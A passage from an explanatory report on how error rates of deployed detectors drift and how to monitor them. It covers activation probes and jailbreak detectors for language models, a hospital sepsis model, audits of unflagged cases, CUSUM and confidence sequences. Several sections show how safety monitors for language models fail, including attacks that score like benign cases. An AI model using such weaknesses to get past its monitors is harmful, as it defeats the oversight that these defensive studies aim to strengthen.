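AUROC can still help show whether moving the threshold would be enough. If all scores have risen by 0.5, raising the threshold by 0.5 restores both original error rates. If benign scores have spread out by 20%, a threshold of 2.79 brings the false-positive rate back to 1%, but recall drops from 37% to 21%. The score now separates the classes less well, so the builder would need a better score to recover the lost recall.

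### Drift that leaves the error rate unchanged

Suppose every benign case with a score below 1 now scores one point lower. This changes the scores of 84% of benign cases, and a statistical comparison with the old scores would quickly show a difference. But every case stays on the same side of the threshold, so the detector makes the same errors as before.

Drift can also leave the score unchanged. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so it responds to movement in only one direction among thousands. Movement at right angles to that direction has no effect.

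*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) gives a real example. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, which are language models before the training that turns them into chatbots. He then used the probes unchanged on two successors of each base model: the developer's own chat model and a distilled model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger system.

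In each model, he measured the direction from the average activation for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones. In the successors, this direction had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. But the probes, which were trained on the 450 prompts in XSTest, changed in AUROC by only −0.011 to +0.027 on prompt types held out from training, and the size of the rotation did not predict the change. In the distilled models, the probes also kept more of the separation between the classes than the angle alone would predict, which suggests that part of the movement was in directions the probes ignore.

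### Harmful shift

Since some drift does no damage, a monitor needs a definition of the drift that matters. A **harmful shift** is drift that raises the error rate beyond a stated tolerance:

error rate after the change > error rate before the change + tolerance

To apply the definition, someone has to choose which error rate matters. If the false-positive rate can change by at most half a percentage point, the wider spread of benign scores is harmful and the fall in prevalence is not. For staff who have to read every flag, the fall in prevalence is worse because precision drops to 4%.

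The same shift can harm one organisation and help another. When all scores rise by 0.5, an organisation with a 1% limit on false positives has a serious problem. But if another organisation uses the same threshold and counts each miss as 20 false positives, its weighted error total per 100,000 cases falls from 13,550 to about 11,980. The original threshold was too high for that weighting, and the drift happens to correct this.

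### When the monitored model changes

AUROC did not show everything that happened to the probes Tsatsos moved to new models. He also tested them on prompts from outside XSTest, including 500 ordinary instructions, such as a request for tips on staying healthy, and 1,319 prompts from the OR-Bench collection that sound harmful but are benign. The threshold was the probe's default, an estimated probability of one half.

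On the base models, the probes flagged at most 3% of the ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of those benign prompts. Yet the probes' AUROC for separating them from prompts that OR-Bench labels toxic changed by only −0.015 to +0.042. This is close to the example in which all scores rise together. The rise need not be large, because many of the benign prompts score near the threshold. If their scores were normally distributed, a rise of half a standard deviation would increase the false-positive rate from 35% to 55%.

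The study's claim that a probe can be reused on a successor model is therefore about ranking. Tsatsos advises anyone who deploys such a probe to recalibrate it and to measure its false-positive rate on their own data.

Changing the prompts worsened the ranking more than changing the model did. On the base models, AUROC was 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest but 0.67 to 0.84 on OR-Bench. A threshold set on XSTest also did not transfer to OR-Bench, because the unsafe prompts there scored lower. XSTest uses the same alarming words in its safe and unsafe prompts ("kill a Python process", for example), which should stop a probe from relying on those words. The OR-Bench results suggest that the probes still responded partly to how harmful a prompt sounded.

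OR-Bench collects the prompts most likely to cause false positives, so a false-positive rate of 29% to 42% on it does not mean that a chatbot would block a third of its users. The overall rate depends on how common such prompts are. Suppose a probe flags 1% of ordinary benign requests and 35% of benign requests that merely sound harmful. If the second kind makes up 1% of benign traffic, the overall false-positive rate is 1.3%. If a news story raises their share to 10%, the rate rises to 4.4%, even though the probe classifies every request exactly as before.

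The study has other limits. Nobody had validated the default threshold on any data, so part of the high rate may come from a poor initial threshold. OR-Bench's labels come from a moderation process that can be wrong. All the distilled models came from one developer's recipe, so other kinds of update could shift the scores by a larger or smaller amount.

### Calibrating on the wrong traffic

A threshold can also be wrong from the first day if the builder calibrated it on prompts unlike those that users send. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) measured this for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a language model past its safety training. The paper tested five detectors on four chat models. Four of the detectors used the model's internal signals, and the fifth measured how unusual the text was.

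For each combination, they set the threshold to flag 5% of 200 benign prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured the false-positive rate on benign prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real people's messages to chatbots.

For the MTK detector, the error rate on other Dolly prompts stayed close to 5% in the only chat model with a reported result. On ToxicChat, it ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% depending on the chat model, or 2.3 to 5.4 times the intended 5%. The other detectors had the same problem. On each of the two real-user collections, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and chat model exceeded 5%.

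With only 200 calibration prompts, some of the excess could be bad luck. But the researchers calculated that chance would seldom push the measured rate above about 9%, and most of the rates on ToxicChat were higher. When they recalibrated MTK on equally small samples from ToxicChat, its false-positive rate was lower than with the Dolly threshold. The main cause was therefore the kind of prompt in the calibration set rather than the number of prompts. Dolly prompts received lower scores than real messages did, so they produced a threshold that was too low. The safety margin of the order-statistic method would not have prevented this, because it allows only for an unlucky sample from the right population.

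When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts instead, its false-positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts was between 3.2% and 5.4%. Thresholds also carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though not perfectly. A builder with no traffic yet would probably do better to calibrate on real messages from another service than on tidy instructions.

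The exact size of the excess is uncertain because an automatic process labelled the WildChat prompts, and some of those counted as false positives may have been harmful. However, removing the prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference. The study also compares collections at a single point in time, so it shows that a change in benign traffic can affect the error rate, but not how fast such changes happen in a working service.

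### Ordinary typos

Changes much smaller than a new population of users can also move scores. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added ordinary typing mistakes to messages and examined how a probe's scores changed. In one example, the user asks for the capital of "Crance". The language model, Llama 3.1 8B, correctly answered with the capital of France, but its activations at the end of the message were very different from those for the correctly spelled question.

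The effect depends on where the mistake is. A typo turns the activation at the misspelled word by 43 to 56 degrees on average. About ten tokens later, the disturbance is less than 15% of its original size. Many probes take their input only from the last token of the user's message, so a mistake near the end affects them most.

To test this, the researchers combined mistakes that a hurried person might make near the end of a message, such as hitting a neighbouring key or typing a full stop instead of a question mark. They changed an average of 3.3 characters per message. Among benign messages, the median change in the probe's score was zero, and the score rose by an average of 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. But for one benign message in 20, the score rose by 0.185 or more.

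So most scores stay about the same while a few rise a lot. This resembles the wider spread of benign scores in the running example more than it resembles a uniform rise. The average change is a poor guide to the danger, because even a few large rises can matter when the false-positive rate has to be low.

Probes that combine information from the whole message gave much steadier scores. With the three such probes, the scores of one benign message in 20 rose by at least 0.007 to 0.014, depending on the design.

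These figures don't measure how many more benign messages a deployed probe would flag. David and colleagues chose a new threshold for each condition to keep the false-positive rate at 1%, and did not report the rate at the old threshold. They describe the combination of mistakes as a stress test and do not claim it matches what real users type.

Another part of the study did use a fixed threshold. The researchers repeatedly trained probes on 28 of 29 collections of messages and tested them on the one left out. When all 29 collections contributed to training, the probe's AUROC was 0.998. But when they left out APIGen-MT, a benign collection of conversations in which a model uses software tools, all five kinds of probe wrongly flagged more than 97% of it.

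That is one of the worst results among the 29 collections, and several others caused little trouble. Still, it shows how much a false-positive rate can change when a service adds a feature that produces a new kind of benign conversation. APIGen-MT has no AUROC of its own because it contains no harmful cases.

### A sepsis detector in American hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-documented example from medicine. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes software for electronic health records, released the model in 2018. It scores each hospital patient every 15 minutes. When a score reaches the threshold, the software sends staff a flag, which hospitals call an alert. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

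In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, the first large independent test of the model, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) found that it worked badly. They examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%.

At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases. Its recall was 33%, its false-positive rate 17% and its precision 12%. Its AUROC was 0.63. The model also added little to what doctors already knew, finding only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly.

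Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. The gap between that and the Michigan team's result is not necessarily drift, because the two defined sepsis differently. The University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers, who accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but objected that it defined sepsis by billing codes. The Michigan team also used clinical criteria. The model's measured error therefore depended on how sepsis was defined, as it does under concept drift, even though the patients had not changed.

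The COVID-19 pandemic then changed the mix of patients in hospitals. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan switched off the flags because nurses said there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the flags at 24 hospitals in four health systems. They used the same threshold of 6 and counted at most one flag per patient per day.

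| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Flags per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients flagged | 9% | 21% |

The number of patients fell by 35%, but the number of flags rose by 43%. By the fifth week after the first case, the model was flagging 23% of patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that this version of the model had fixed coefficients, so its formula did not change. The rise must have come from a change in the patients or in the way staff recorded their data.

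The study did not measure accuracy, so it does not show whether the extra flags were false positives. The researchers point out that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and that this can explain the higher share of patients flagged. If healthy patients stay away and the model treats everyone else as before, the share rises while the number of flags stays the same or falls. But the number rose by 410 a day, so more patients were reaching the threshold, whether or not they had sepsis.

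More sepsis alone probably doesn't explain the rise in the share of patients flagged. In the 2021 validation, patients with sepsis were only about twice as likely to be flagged as patients without it. If the error rates had stayed the same, the share flagged would have less than doubled even if every patient had sepsis, but it more than doubled. This suggests that scores also rose among patients with sepsis, patients without it, or both. The comparison is rough because the validation counted whole stays and the later study counted patients per day. The false-positive rate may not have risen, since sepsis cases could instead have become easier to recognise.

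Even correct flags could have been a burden. The researchers note that hospitals had designed their sepsis response for bacterial infections, so it may not suit patients with a virus.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune to its own past patients. According to the company, 95 health care organisations used the new version in August 2025, but more than 100 still used the original.

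*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of the sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The second version ranked patients better than the first in all four, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, but the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases varied greatly between systems.

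| Health system | Threshold for 60% recall | False-positive rate | Precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 17% | 13% | 0.82 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 12% | 26% | 0.85 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 6% | 25% | 0.90 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 4% | 20% | 0.92 |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. If Emory had copied Michigan's 14, it would have flagged more patients without sepsis than it needed to. The same product can therefore need very different thresholds for different patient populations, although tuning may account for part of the variation, because each health system had its own version of the model. Because this comparison is between hospitals, it doesn't show how quickly any one hospital's error rates drift.

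The detector itself might also cause drift. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis partly because of orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. A doctor who sees a flag may be more likely to place those orders, which would make the flag look correct. Sepsis rates after the new version was introduced were consistent with earlier ones, and all four health systems had already been using flags from the first version. These facts make a large effect less likely but don't rule out a smaller one.

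## Detecting a changed error rate when some cases are labelled

After deployment, the operator of a detector can measure its errors only on cases whose true class is known. Most of these are flagged cases, because staff seldom review anything else. For example, suppose a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% and a recall of 80% screens a million cases, of which 0.1% are harmful.

| | Harmful | Benign |
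|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 9,990 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 989,010 |

Reviewing all 10,790 flags would show that 800 are correct, a precision of 7.4%. The other 9,990 are false, and because nearly all of the million cases are benign, this gives a false-positive rate of 1.0%. But reviewing flags does not reveal misses. If there were 2,000 misses instead of 200, recall would be 29% instead of 80%, and the review would still find 800 correct flags and 9,990 false ones.

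Labels are **selective** when an earlier decision determines which cases are labelled. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem for machine learning in 2017, though medical researchers had long studied a version called verification bias. If doctors order a biopsy only when a scan looks suspicious, they rarely learn about the cancers the scan missed. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples from credit, policing, child welfare, financial auditing and social media moderation.

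More data of the same kind does not help. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) points out that selective labels do not determine a model's average loss without further assumptions. Statisticians often correct a biased sample by giving more weight to the kinds of case it under-represents, but De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail here. A fixed threshold is an extreme example, because if nobody ever reviews cases below it, there are no labelled cases from that range to weight more heavily.

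Some organisations assume the problem is small. *Behavioral event detection and rate estimation for autonomous vehicle evaluation* (2023) describes how people at the driverless-car company Waymo review driving events picked out by an algorithm. For simplicity, the paper assumes that the algorithm has perfect recall, so the reviewers only have to remove its false positives.

### Auditing unflagged cases

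The direct remedy is to review a random sample of the unflagged cases. In the example, 200 of the 989,210 unflagged cases are harmful, or about one in 5,000, so an auditor has to review about 50,000 cases to find ten misses. At a minute each, that takes more than 800 hours. Ten misses give only a rough estimate of recall, which could plausibly be anywhere between 69% and 89%. Estimating the number of misses to within 20% would require finding about 100 of them.

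A small audit can find no misses even when the classifier has missed many cases. By the rule of three, 5,000 reviews without a miss are compatible with up to about 600 misses among the unflagged cases, which would mean a recall of 57%.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that accuracy should mean precision and recall. They built a simple keyword filter for 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which 5.9% were toxic. The filter classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. To their knowledge, only Facebook, YouTube and Snap published prevalence figures, which a platform can combine with its number of correct removals to calculate recall.

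### Reviewing more cases near the threshold

Most misses score just below the threshold, so an auditor can find more of them by concentrating on cases in that range. Suppose the scores follow two normal curves that produce the error rates in the example, with the threshold at 2.326. The auditor divides the unflagged cases into two groups and reviews 10,000 in total.

| Score | Unflagged cases | Misses among them | Cases reviewed | Cases that each review represents |
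|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2.326 | 148,700 | 185 | 6,000 | 25 |
| Below 1 | 840,500 | 15 | 4,000 | 210 |

Adding up the misses found would exaggerate their number, because the auditor looked where misses are common. To correct for this, each miss found in the upper group counts as 25 misses and each one in the lower group as 210. The total is then right on average and about as precise as an estimate from 25,000 reviews chosen at random. If the chance of reviewing a case were proportional to the square root of its probability of being harmful, which is the best possible weighting, about 12,000 reviews would give the same precision as 50,000 chosen at random.

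Wei and colleagues found a similar saving when they grouped the comments that passed their filter by the score of a separate classifier. When they chose the groups and sample sizes well, this saved up to half of the labels that random sampling needed. But they had trained that classifier on 100,000 labelled comments, which a new platform might not have.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, estimated the share of all cases that the model got wrong, not only the misses. They compared two ways of choosing which cases to label, and a combination of both. Stratified sampling divides the cases into groups, called strata, and samples each group in proportion to its size. Importance sampling selects a case more often if the model's score suggests a mistake. In the table, a value of 6 means that the estimate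 is about as precise as one from labelling six times as many randomly chosen cases.

| Data | Labels | Groups only | Score weighting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Digits (a smaller collection) | 80 | – | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| Private company data | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |

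The gain was largest where errors were rare, in MNIST (1% of cases) and the company's data (0.4%). On the breast-cancer data, weighting by score alone was slightly worse than random sampling. Adding groups corrected this, but it made the estimate worse on the smaller digits collection. The researchers also tried several strengths of weighting, but an auditor with no labels yet could not tell which would work best.

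Weighted audits are least reliable when a harmful case gets a very low score. In the example above, a single miss found in the lower group adds 210 to the estimate, more than the true total of 200. Reviewing only cases near the threshold avoids such jumps, but it can overlook a successful evasion. Suppose attackers send 1,000 new attacks that score exactly like benign cases. The detector now misses about 1,190 attacks, but auditing only the upper group would give an estimate of about 330. The 4,000 reviews in the lower group would find about four of the new attacks, so every unflagged case should have some chance of review.

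### CUSUM

Once labels arrive regularly, the operator has to decide when a run of errors is too long to be bad luck. The classical method is **CUSUM**, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. To watch for a rise in the false-positive rate from p₀ to p₁, it goes through the benign cases in order:

1. Start with a total W of 0.
2. If the detector flagged the case, add ln(p₁/p₀) to W. If it did not, add ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is negative.
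3. If W is now below 0, set it to 0.
4. If W has reached a limit b, raise an alarm. Otherwise go on to the next case.

When testing for a rise in the false-flag rate from 1% to 2%, each false flag adds 0.693 to W and each correctly unflagged case subtracts 0.0102. While the rate is 1%, the steps average −0.0031, so W stays close to 0. After the rate doubles, they average +0.0039 and W climbs. Resetting W to 0 keeps a long period at the low rate from hiding a later rise.

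When harmful cases are rare, this monitor needs labels only for flagged cases, because the operator can count every unflagged case as benign with very little error. A CUSUM for misses requires much more review because it needs labelled harmful cases. Detecting a rise in the miss rate from 20% to 40%, with about 1,000 harmful cases between false alarms, takes about 66 labelled harmful cases. At 0.1% prevalence, an auditor would have to review about 66,000 random cases to find that many.

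Raising b makes false alarms less frequent but delays detection. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* with 500 random numbers that average 0, followed by others that average 0.1. With b = 2, CUSUM raised an alarm 60 numbers after the change. With b = 1, it would have raised a false alarm at the 112th number.

The trade-off is between the **average run length**, which is the average number of cases before a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the **detection delay**, which is the average number of cases between a real change and the alarm. The delay also depends on the data before the change. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) distinguishes a measure of delay that assumes the least favourable earlier data from one that averages over the possible earlier data.

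Xie and colleagues give a formula for the delay when false alarms are very rare:

delay ≈ ln(average run length) / D

D is the average amount that each case adds to W after the change, before any reset to 0. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the new data are from the old. The formula follows because W has to rise to b and gains an average of D per case. When the run length is large enough, no method with the same run length can have a much shorter delay.

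For a run length of 10,000, ln(10,000) is 9.21. The table uses a separate CUSUM for each rise.

| Rise in false-positive rate | D | Benign cases needed | False flags among them | False flags expected at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 0.0039 | 2,350 | 47 | 24 |
| 1% to 5% | 0.0413 | 220 | 11 | 2 |

These delays are too pessimistic. Setting b to 9.21 guarantees a run length of at least 10,000, but in the first row the true run length would be several million. With b just high enough for a run length of 10,000, a more exact approximation gives delays of about 670 and 110 cases.

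CUSUM assumes that the cases are independent and that the operator knows the rates before and after the change. If the false-positive rate rises from 1% to only 1.4%, the average change in W per case is still negative for a CUSUM designed to detect 2%, so it may not raise an alarm for a very long time. CUSUM can also raise a false alarm if the starting rate is higher than the operator assumed. If the operator set the threshold at the fifth-highest of 500 benign scores, there is about a 15% chance that the true rate was above 1.44% from the first day, in which case W would climb although nothing had changed.

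### The Drift Detection Method and ADWIN

Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004) designed the Drift Detection Method for classifiers that continue to learn from new labels. It does not require the operator to specify an error rate in advance. After i labelled cases, it calculates the share of errors so far, p, and the standard deviation s = √(p(1 − p)/i). It remembers the values of p and s from the moment when p + s was lowest, called p_min and s_min. It then uses two limits:

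- It gives a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2 × s_min.
- It declares drift when p + s reaches p_min + 3 × s_min, and the classifier starts again with the cases that have arrived since the warning.

The method assumes that errors are independent and that the error rate falls or stays level unless the data change. It doesn't let the user set the average run length. Since p is an average over the whole history, a long period with few errors also delays detection. If a detector has had 1% errors over 10,000 cases and the rate then doubles, the method signals drift after about 2,500 more cases. If the 1% period lasted 100,000 cases, the method takes about 6,700 more.

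Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues tested three ways of estimating an error rate and found that detecting a change quickly required either a sliding window, which drops old cases, or a fading factor, which gradually reduces their weight. Fading factors were faster to compute and did not require storing past cases.

**ADWIN**, short for adaptive windowing, adjusts the length of the window. It divides the window at many different points and compares the average error before and after each. If any two averages differ by more than chance would allow, it drops the older part. The window therefore grows while the error rate is steady and shrinks after a change. The operator chooses only a confidence level. ADWIN assumes that cases are independent and that errors have a limited range, but it doesn't assume any particular error rate before or after the change. Because its allowance for chance has to work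 for any such data and every dividing point, it can be slow to detect a small rise. In Pears and Sakthithasan's tests on a variety of datasets, their own method detected real changes about as well as ADWIN, with fewer false detections and much less computation.

### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

Another plan is to run a standard statistical test on each day's labels and raise an alarm whenever the result is significant at the 5% level. If nothing changes, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over 100 independent days, the chance of at least one is

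1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

Testing all the data so far, instead of only the latest day's, means that successive tests share data, which lowers this figure, but not to 5%. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) includes a simulation in which an ordinary lower limit for an average, with a 10% error allowance, is recalculated as data come in. The limit had at most a 10% chance of being wrong when checked once, but with repeated checks, the chance that it had been wrong at some point quickly rose above 10%.

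The operator could use a stricter level for each test. For 100 tests with a total false-alarm chance of 5%, each test would need a level of 0.05%. The difference in error rates would then have to be about twice as large to count as significant. The operator must also choose the number of tests in advance. An operator who wants to keep testing indefinitely can use half of the 5% for the first test, a quarter for the second and so on, but Podkopaev and Ramdas found that the limits then stopped getting tighter as more data arrived.

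### Confidence sequences

A **confidence sequence** is a series of confidence limits, one computed after each case, that are all correct at once with a stated probability. The operator can therefore check it as often as they like.

A bet shows how this is possible. Start with €1 and go through the benign cases. Double the money for every false flag, and multiply it by 0.98/0.99 for every case that the detector correctly leaves unflagged. If the false-positive rate is 1%, the average multiplier is

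0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1

The bet is therefore fair. By Ville's inequality, a fair bet that starts with €1 and can never fall below zero has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching €20. An operator who raises an alarm at €20 can therefore check after every case, indefinitely, and the total chance of a false alarm is still at most 5%. To build a confidence sequence, the operator makes the same kind of bet against other possible error rates and excludes each rate against which the bet reaches €20.

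CUSUM adds up the logarithms of the same multipliers but never lets the total fall below 0, which is equivalent to topping the money up to €1 whenever it drops lower. Topped-up money will eventually reach any target by luck, so CUSUM guarantees only that false alarms are infrequent. A bet without top-ups detects a change more slowly after a long good period, because it has been losing money throughout. If the false-positive rate doubles at the start, this bet reaches €20 after about 770 cases. If the rate doubles after 10,000 normal cases, the bet has lost almost everything and needs about 8,700 more cases to reach €20.

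### Alarms for harmful shifts only

Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences to detect harmful shifts, meaning those that raise the error rate beyond a chosen tolerance, and to ignore the rest. Their method has three steps:

1. Before deployment, use labelled cases to calculate an upper limit U for the original error rate.
2. After each new labelled case, calculate a lower limit L for the average error rate since deployment, using a confidence sequence.
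3. Raise an alarm if L is greater than U plus the tolerance.

If the upper limit and the confidence sequence each have a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This guarantee does not depend on the kind of drift. Some confidence sequences require the error rate to stay constant after deployment, but the researchers also use one that allows it to change.

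The method avoids false alarms but misses some harmful shifts. Suppose a detector had 10% errors on its test set, and the upper limit on its true error rate is 12.5%. With a tolerance of five points, the method raises an alarm only when there is strong evidence that the error rate exceeds 17.5%, although any rate above 15% is probably harmful. A larger test set before deployment would narrow the gap between these two rates.

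In a simulation, the prevalence of one class changed while the classifier stayed fixed. The classifier had been trained on data in which that class made up 25% of cases, and at that share its error rate was about 13%. If the share fell to 10%, the error rate would fall to about 9%, so a monitor that reacted to every change in the data would raise an alarm about an improvement. The method tolerated a rise of up to five percentage points in the error rate, a limit exceeded only when the share is above about 44%. It detected large rises more often and sooner than small ones, and it worked better with confidence limits that adapt to how much the errors vary. In another test, the share rose by ten points every 200 cases, from 25% to 85%, and the method consistently detected the harmful change.

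The researchers also trained a small neural network on clean images of handwritten digits and tested it on distorted ones, with a tolerance of ten points. Only moving the digits within the image consistently caused alarms, and the researchers considered this the least harmful distortion to the human eye. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag over them did not consistently cause alarms. In a third experiment, a classifier of colour photographs gave a set of possible labels for each picture, and only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently made the sets omit the right label too often.

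These experiments support the distinction between drift and harm, but they used artificial distortions and a true label for every image. In practice, the labelled cases must be a random sample, or a weighted sample that the operator corrects for. If only flagged cases were labelled, the method would monitor errors only among those cases, and its guarantee would not cover misses.

Like the Drift Detection Method, this method averages over everything since deployment, so it takes longer to detect a late change. To fix this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every case and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. The method then no longer guarantees that a false alarm will probably never happen. If each test has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm, the average run length before a false alarm is at least 10,000 cases.

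### Combining a few labels with many machine judgments

A language model or another classifier can judge many more cases than people can, but its judgments may be wrong. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a small number of true labels to correct them. In the simplest version, the estimated error rate is

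error rate according to the machine, on the unlabelled cases
+ true error rate on the labelled cases
− error rate according to the machine, on the labelled cases

Suppose the machine marks 8% of 1,500 unlabelled answers as wrong. On 100 other answers, people mark 12% as wrong and the machine marks 7%. The machine therefore seems to underestimate the error rate by five percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 8 + (12 − 7) = 13%. This estimate is right on average however inaccurate the machine is, because any bias appears in both machine figures and cancels out.

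A bad machine still adds random variation. The full method therefore multiplies both machine figures by a number η, which the monitor estimates from past data. The best value is

η = C / ((1 + n/N) × V)

where C is the covariance between the true errors and the errors according to the machine, V is the variance of the machine's figures, n is the number of labelled cases and N is the number of unlabelled ones. If the machine's judgments are unrelated to the truth, η is 0 and the method uses only the true labels. If their correlation with the truth is 0.8, both kinds of error are equally common and there are 15 unlabelled cases for each labelled one, the variance of the estimate falls by 60%.

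The monitor then compares confidence limits as Podkopaev and Ramdas do, with the same false-alarm guarantee. This guarantee holds regardless of the machine's quality, but it requires the labelled and unlabelled cases in each period to come from the same population. It would fail if the labels came from flagged cases, because the machine's mistakes on those cases may be quite different from its mistakes on the others.

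In the experiments, one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones arrived at each step, and the total allowance for false alarms was 25%. The step numbers in the table are approximate.

| Task | Error rate exceeds the limit | Alarm with the combined method | Alarm with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying increasingly noisy images | 600 | 760 | 800 |
| The same, with the classifier judging its own answers | – | 760 | 790 |
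| A language model answering harder questions | 280 | 500 | 530 |

A third monitor used no labels after deployment and had not raised an alarm on the noisy images by the end of the experiment. The combined method shortened the delay by about a fifth on the images and an eighth on the questions. These gains are modest for a method that had 16 times as many cases. One reason is that adding and subtracting the machine's figures widens the range of values the estimate can take, which makes the confidence limits looser. Zhang and colleagues show that the method helps only when the reduction in variance outweighs this effect.

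Alarms came earlier with a better machine judge. With the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the judge, the average alarm on the question-answering task came at step 528 with η fixed at 1 and at step 509 with η estimated from the data. With GPT-4.1, it came at steps 461 and 450, respectively. When no harmful shift had occurred, false alarms stayed below the intended rate. Part of the remaining delay came from the definition of harm rather than a shortage of labels. The harder questions began at step 200, but the average error rate since the start did not exceed the limit until step 280.

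### False alarms and missed changes

A drift monitor is also a threshold detector. In CUSUM, the total W is the score and b is the threshold. A false alarm is a false positive, and a harmful shift that raises no alarm is a miss. The rarer harmful shifts are, the larger the share of alarms that are false, as with a classifier's flags when positive cases are rare.

Suppose a service handles 1,000 benign cases a day, and its false-positive rate doubles twice a year. If CUSUM has an average run length of 10,000 cases between false alarms, it raises about 36 false alarms a year, so only about one alarm in 20 reflects a real change.

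But CUSUM has a much better trade-off than most detectors. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that CUSUM's run length grows exponentially with b, while its delay grows only in proportion to b. Increasing the run length from 10,000 to a million cases reduces false alarms to about one every three years, so that about 85% of alarms are genuine. The delay rises from 670 cases to about 1,800 by the more exact approximation, or from less than a day to less than two days.

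Separate monitors for 20 languages raise 20 times as many false alarms as one monitor for all languages, if every monitor has the same run length. Each separate monitor also receives only a share of the cases, so it takes longer to collect enough to detect a change. However, a single monitor may miss a large change that affects only one language.

### Labels that arrive late

All these delays are measured in labelled cases, so the time spent labelling adds to them. If reviewers at the same service take 30 days to check a flag, a monitor that needs two days of cases will raise an alarm about 32 days after the change. By then, a doubled false-positive rate will have produced about 320 extra false flags. Faster reviews could shorten the delay by up to 30 days, but a faster statistical method could shorten it by two days at most.

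Podkopaev and Ramdas designed their method to accept labels that arrive late or in batches. Its guarantee covers only the cases whose labels have arrived, so its results can be misleading if harmful and benign cases take different times to label. Suppose victims report card fraud after about ten days, but a bank treats a payment as legitimate only when nobody has disputed it for 60 days. Then every unflagged payment from the past month that has a label is a fraud, and a monitor that used labels as they arrived would calculate an error rate of 100% for those payments.

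The bank can avoid this by waiting until all the payments in a group are at least 60 days old. It can get an earlier indication by comparing groups at the same age. For example, it can compare how many frauds customers reported within ten days of payment for June's payments and for July's. A change in how quickly customers report fraud could still look like a change in the detector.

Machine judgments are available immediately, but the combined method still has to wait for true labels, because it corrects the machine's judgments with labels from the same period. An operator who reused last month's correction would be assuming that the machine's mistakes had not changed, and a new kind of fraud could easily cause errors in both the detector and the machine that checks it.

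## Detecting a changed error rate without labels

When labels are too slow or too expensive, an operator may have only the detector's own output to go on. The simplest signal is the **flag rate**, the share of all cases that the detector flags. It adds the correct flags to the false ones:

flag rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

The operator can observe the flag rate on the left side, but the right side contains three unknowns. Suppose a detector starts with a prevalence of 1%, a recall of 81% and a false-positive rate of 1%. In 100,000 cases it raises 810 correct flags and 990 false ones, so its flag rate is 1.8%. The table compares this starting point with three later situations.

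| Situation | Prevalence | Recall | False-positive rate | Flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1% | 81% | 1% | 1.8% | 45% |
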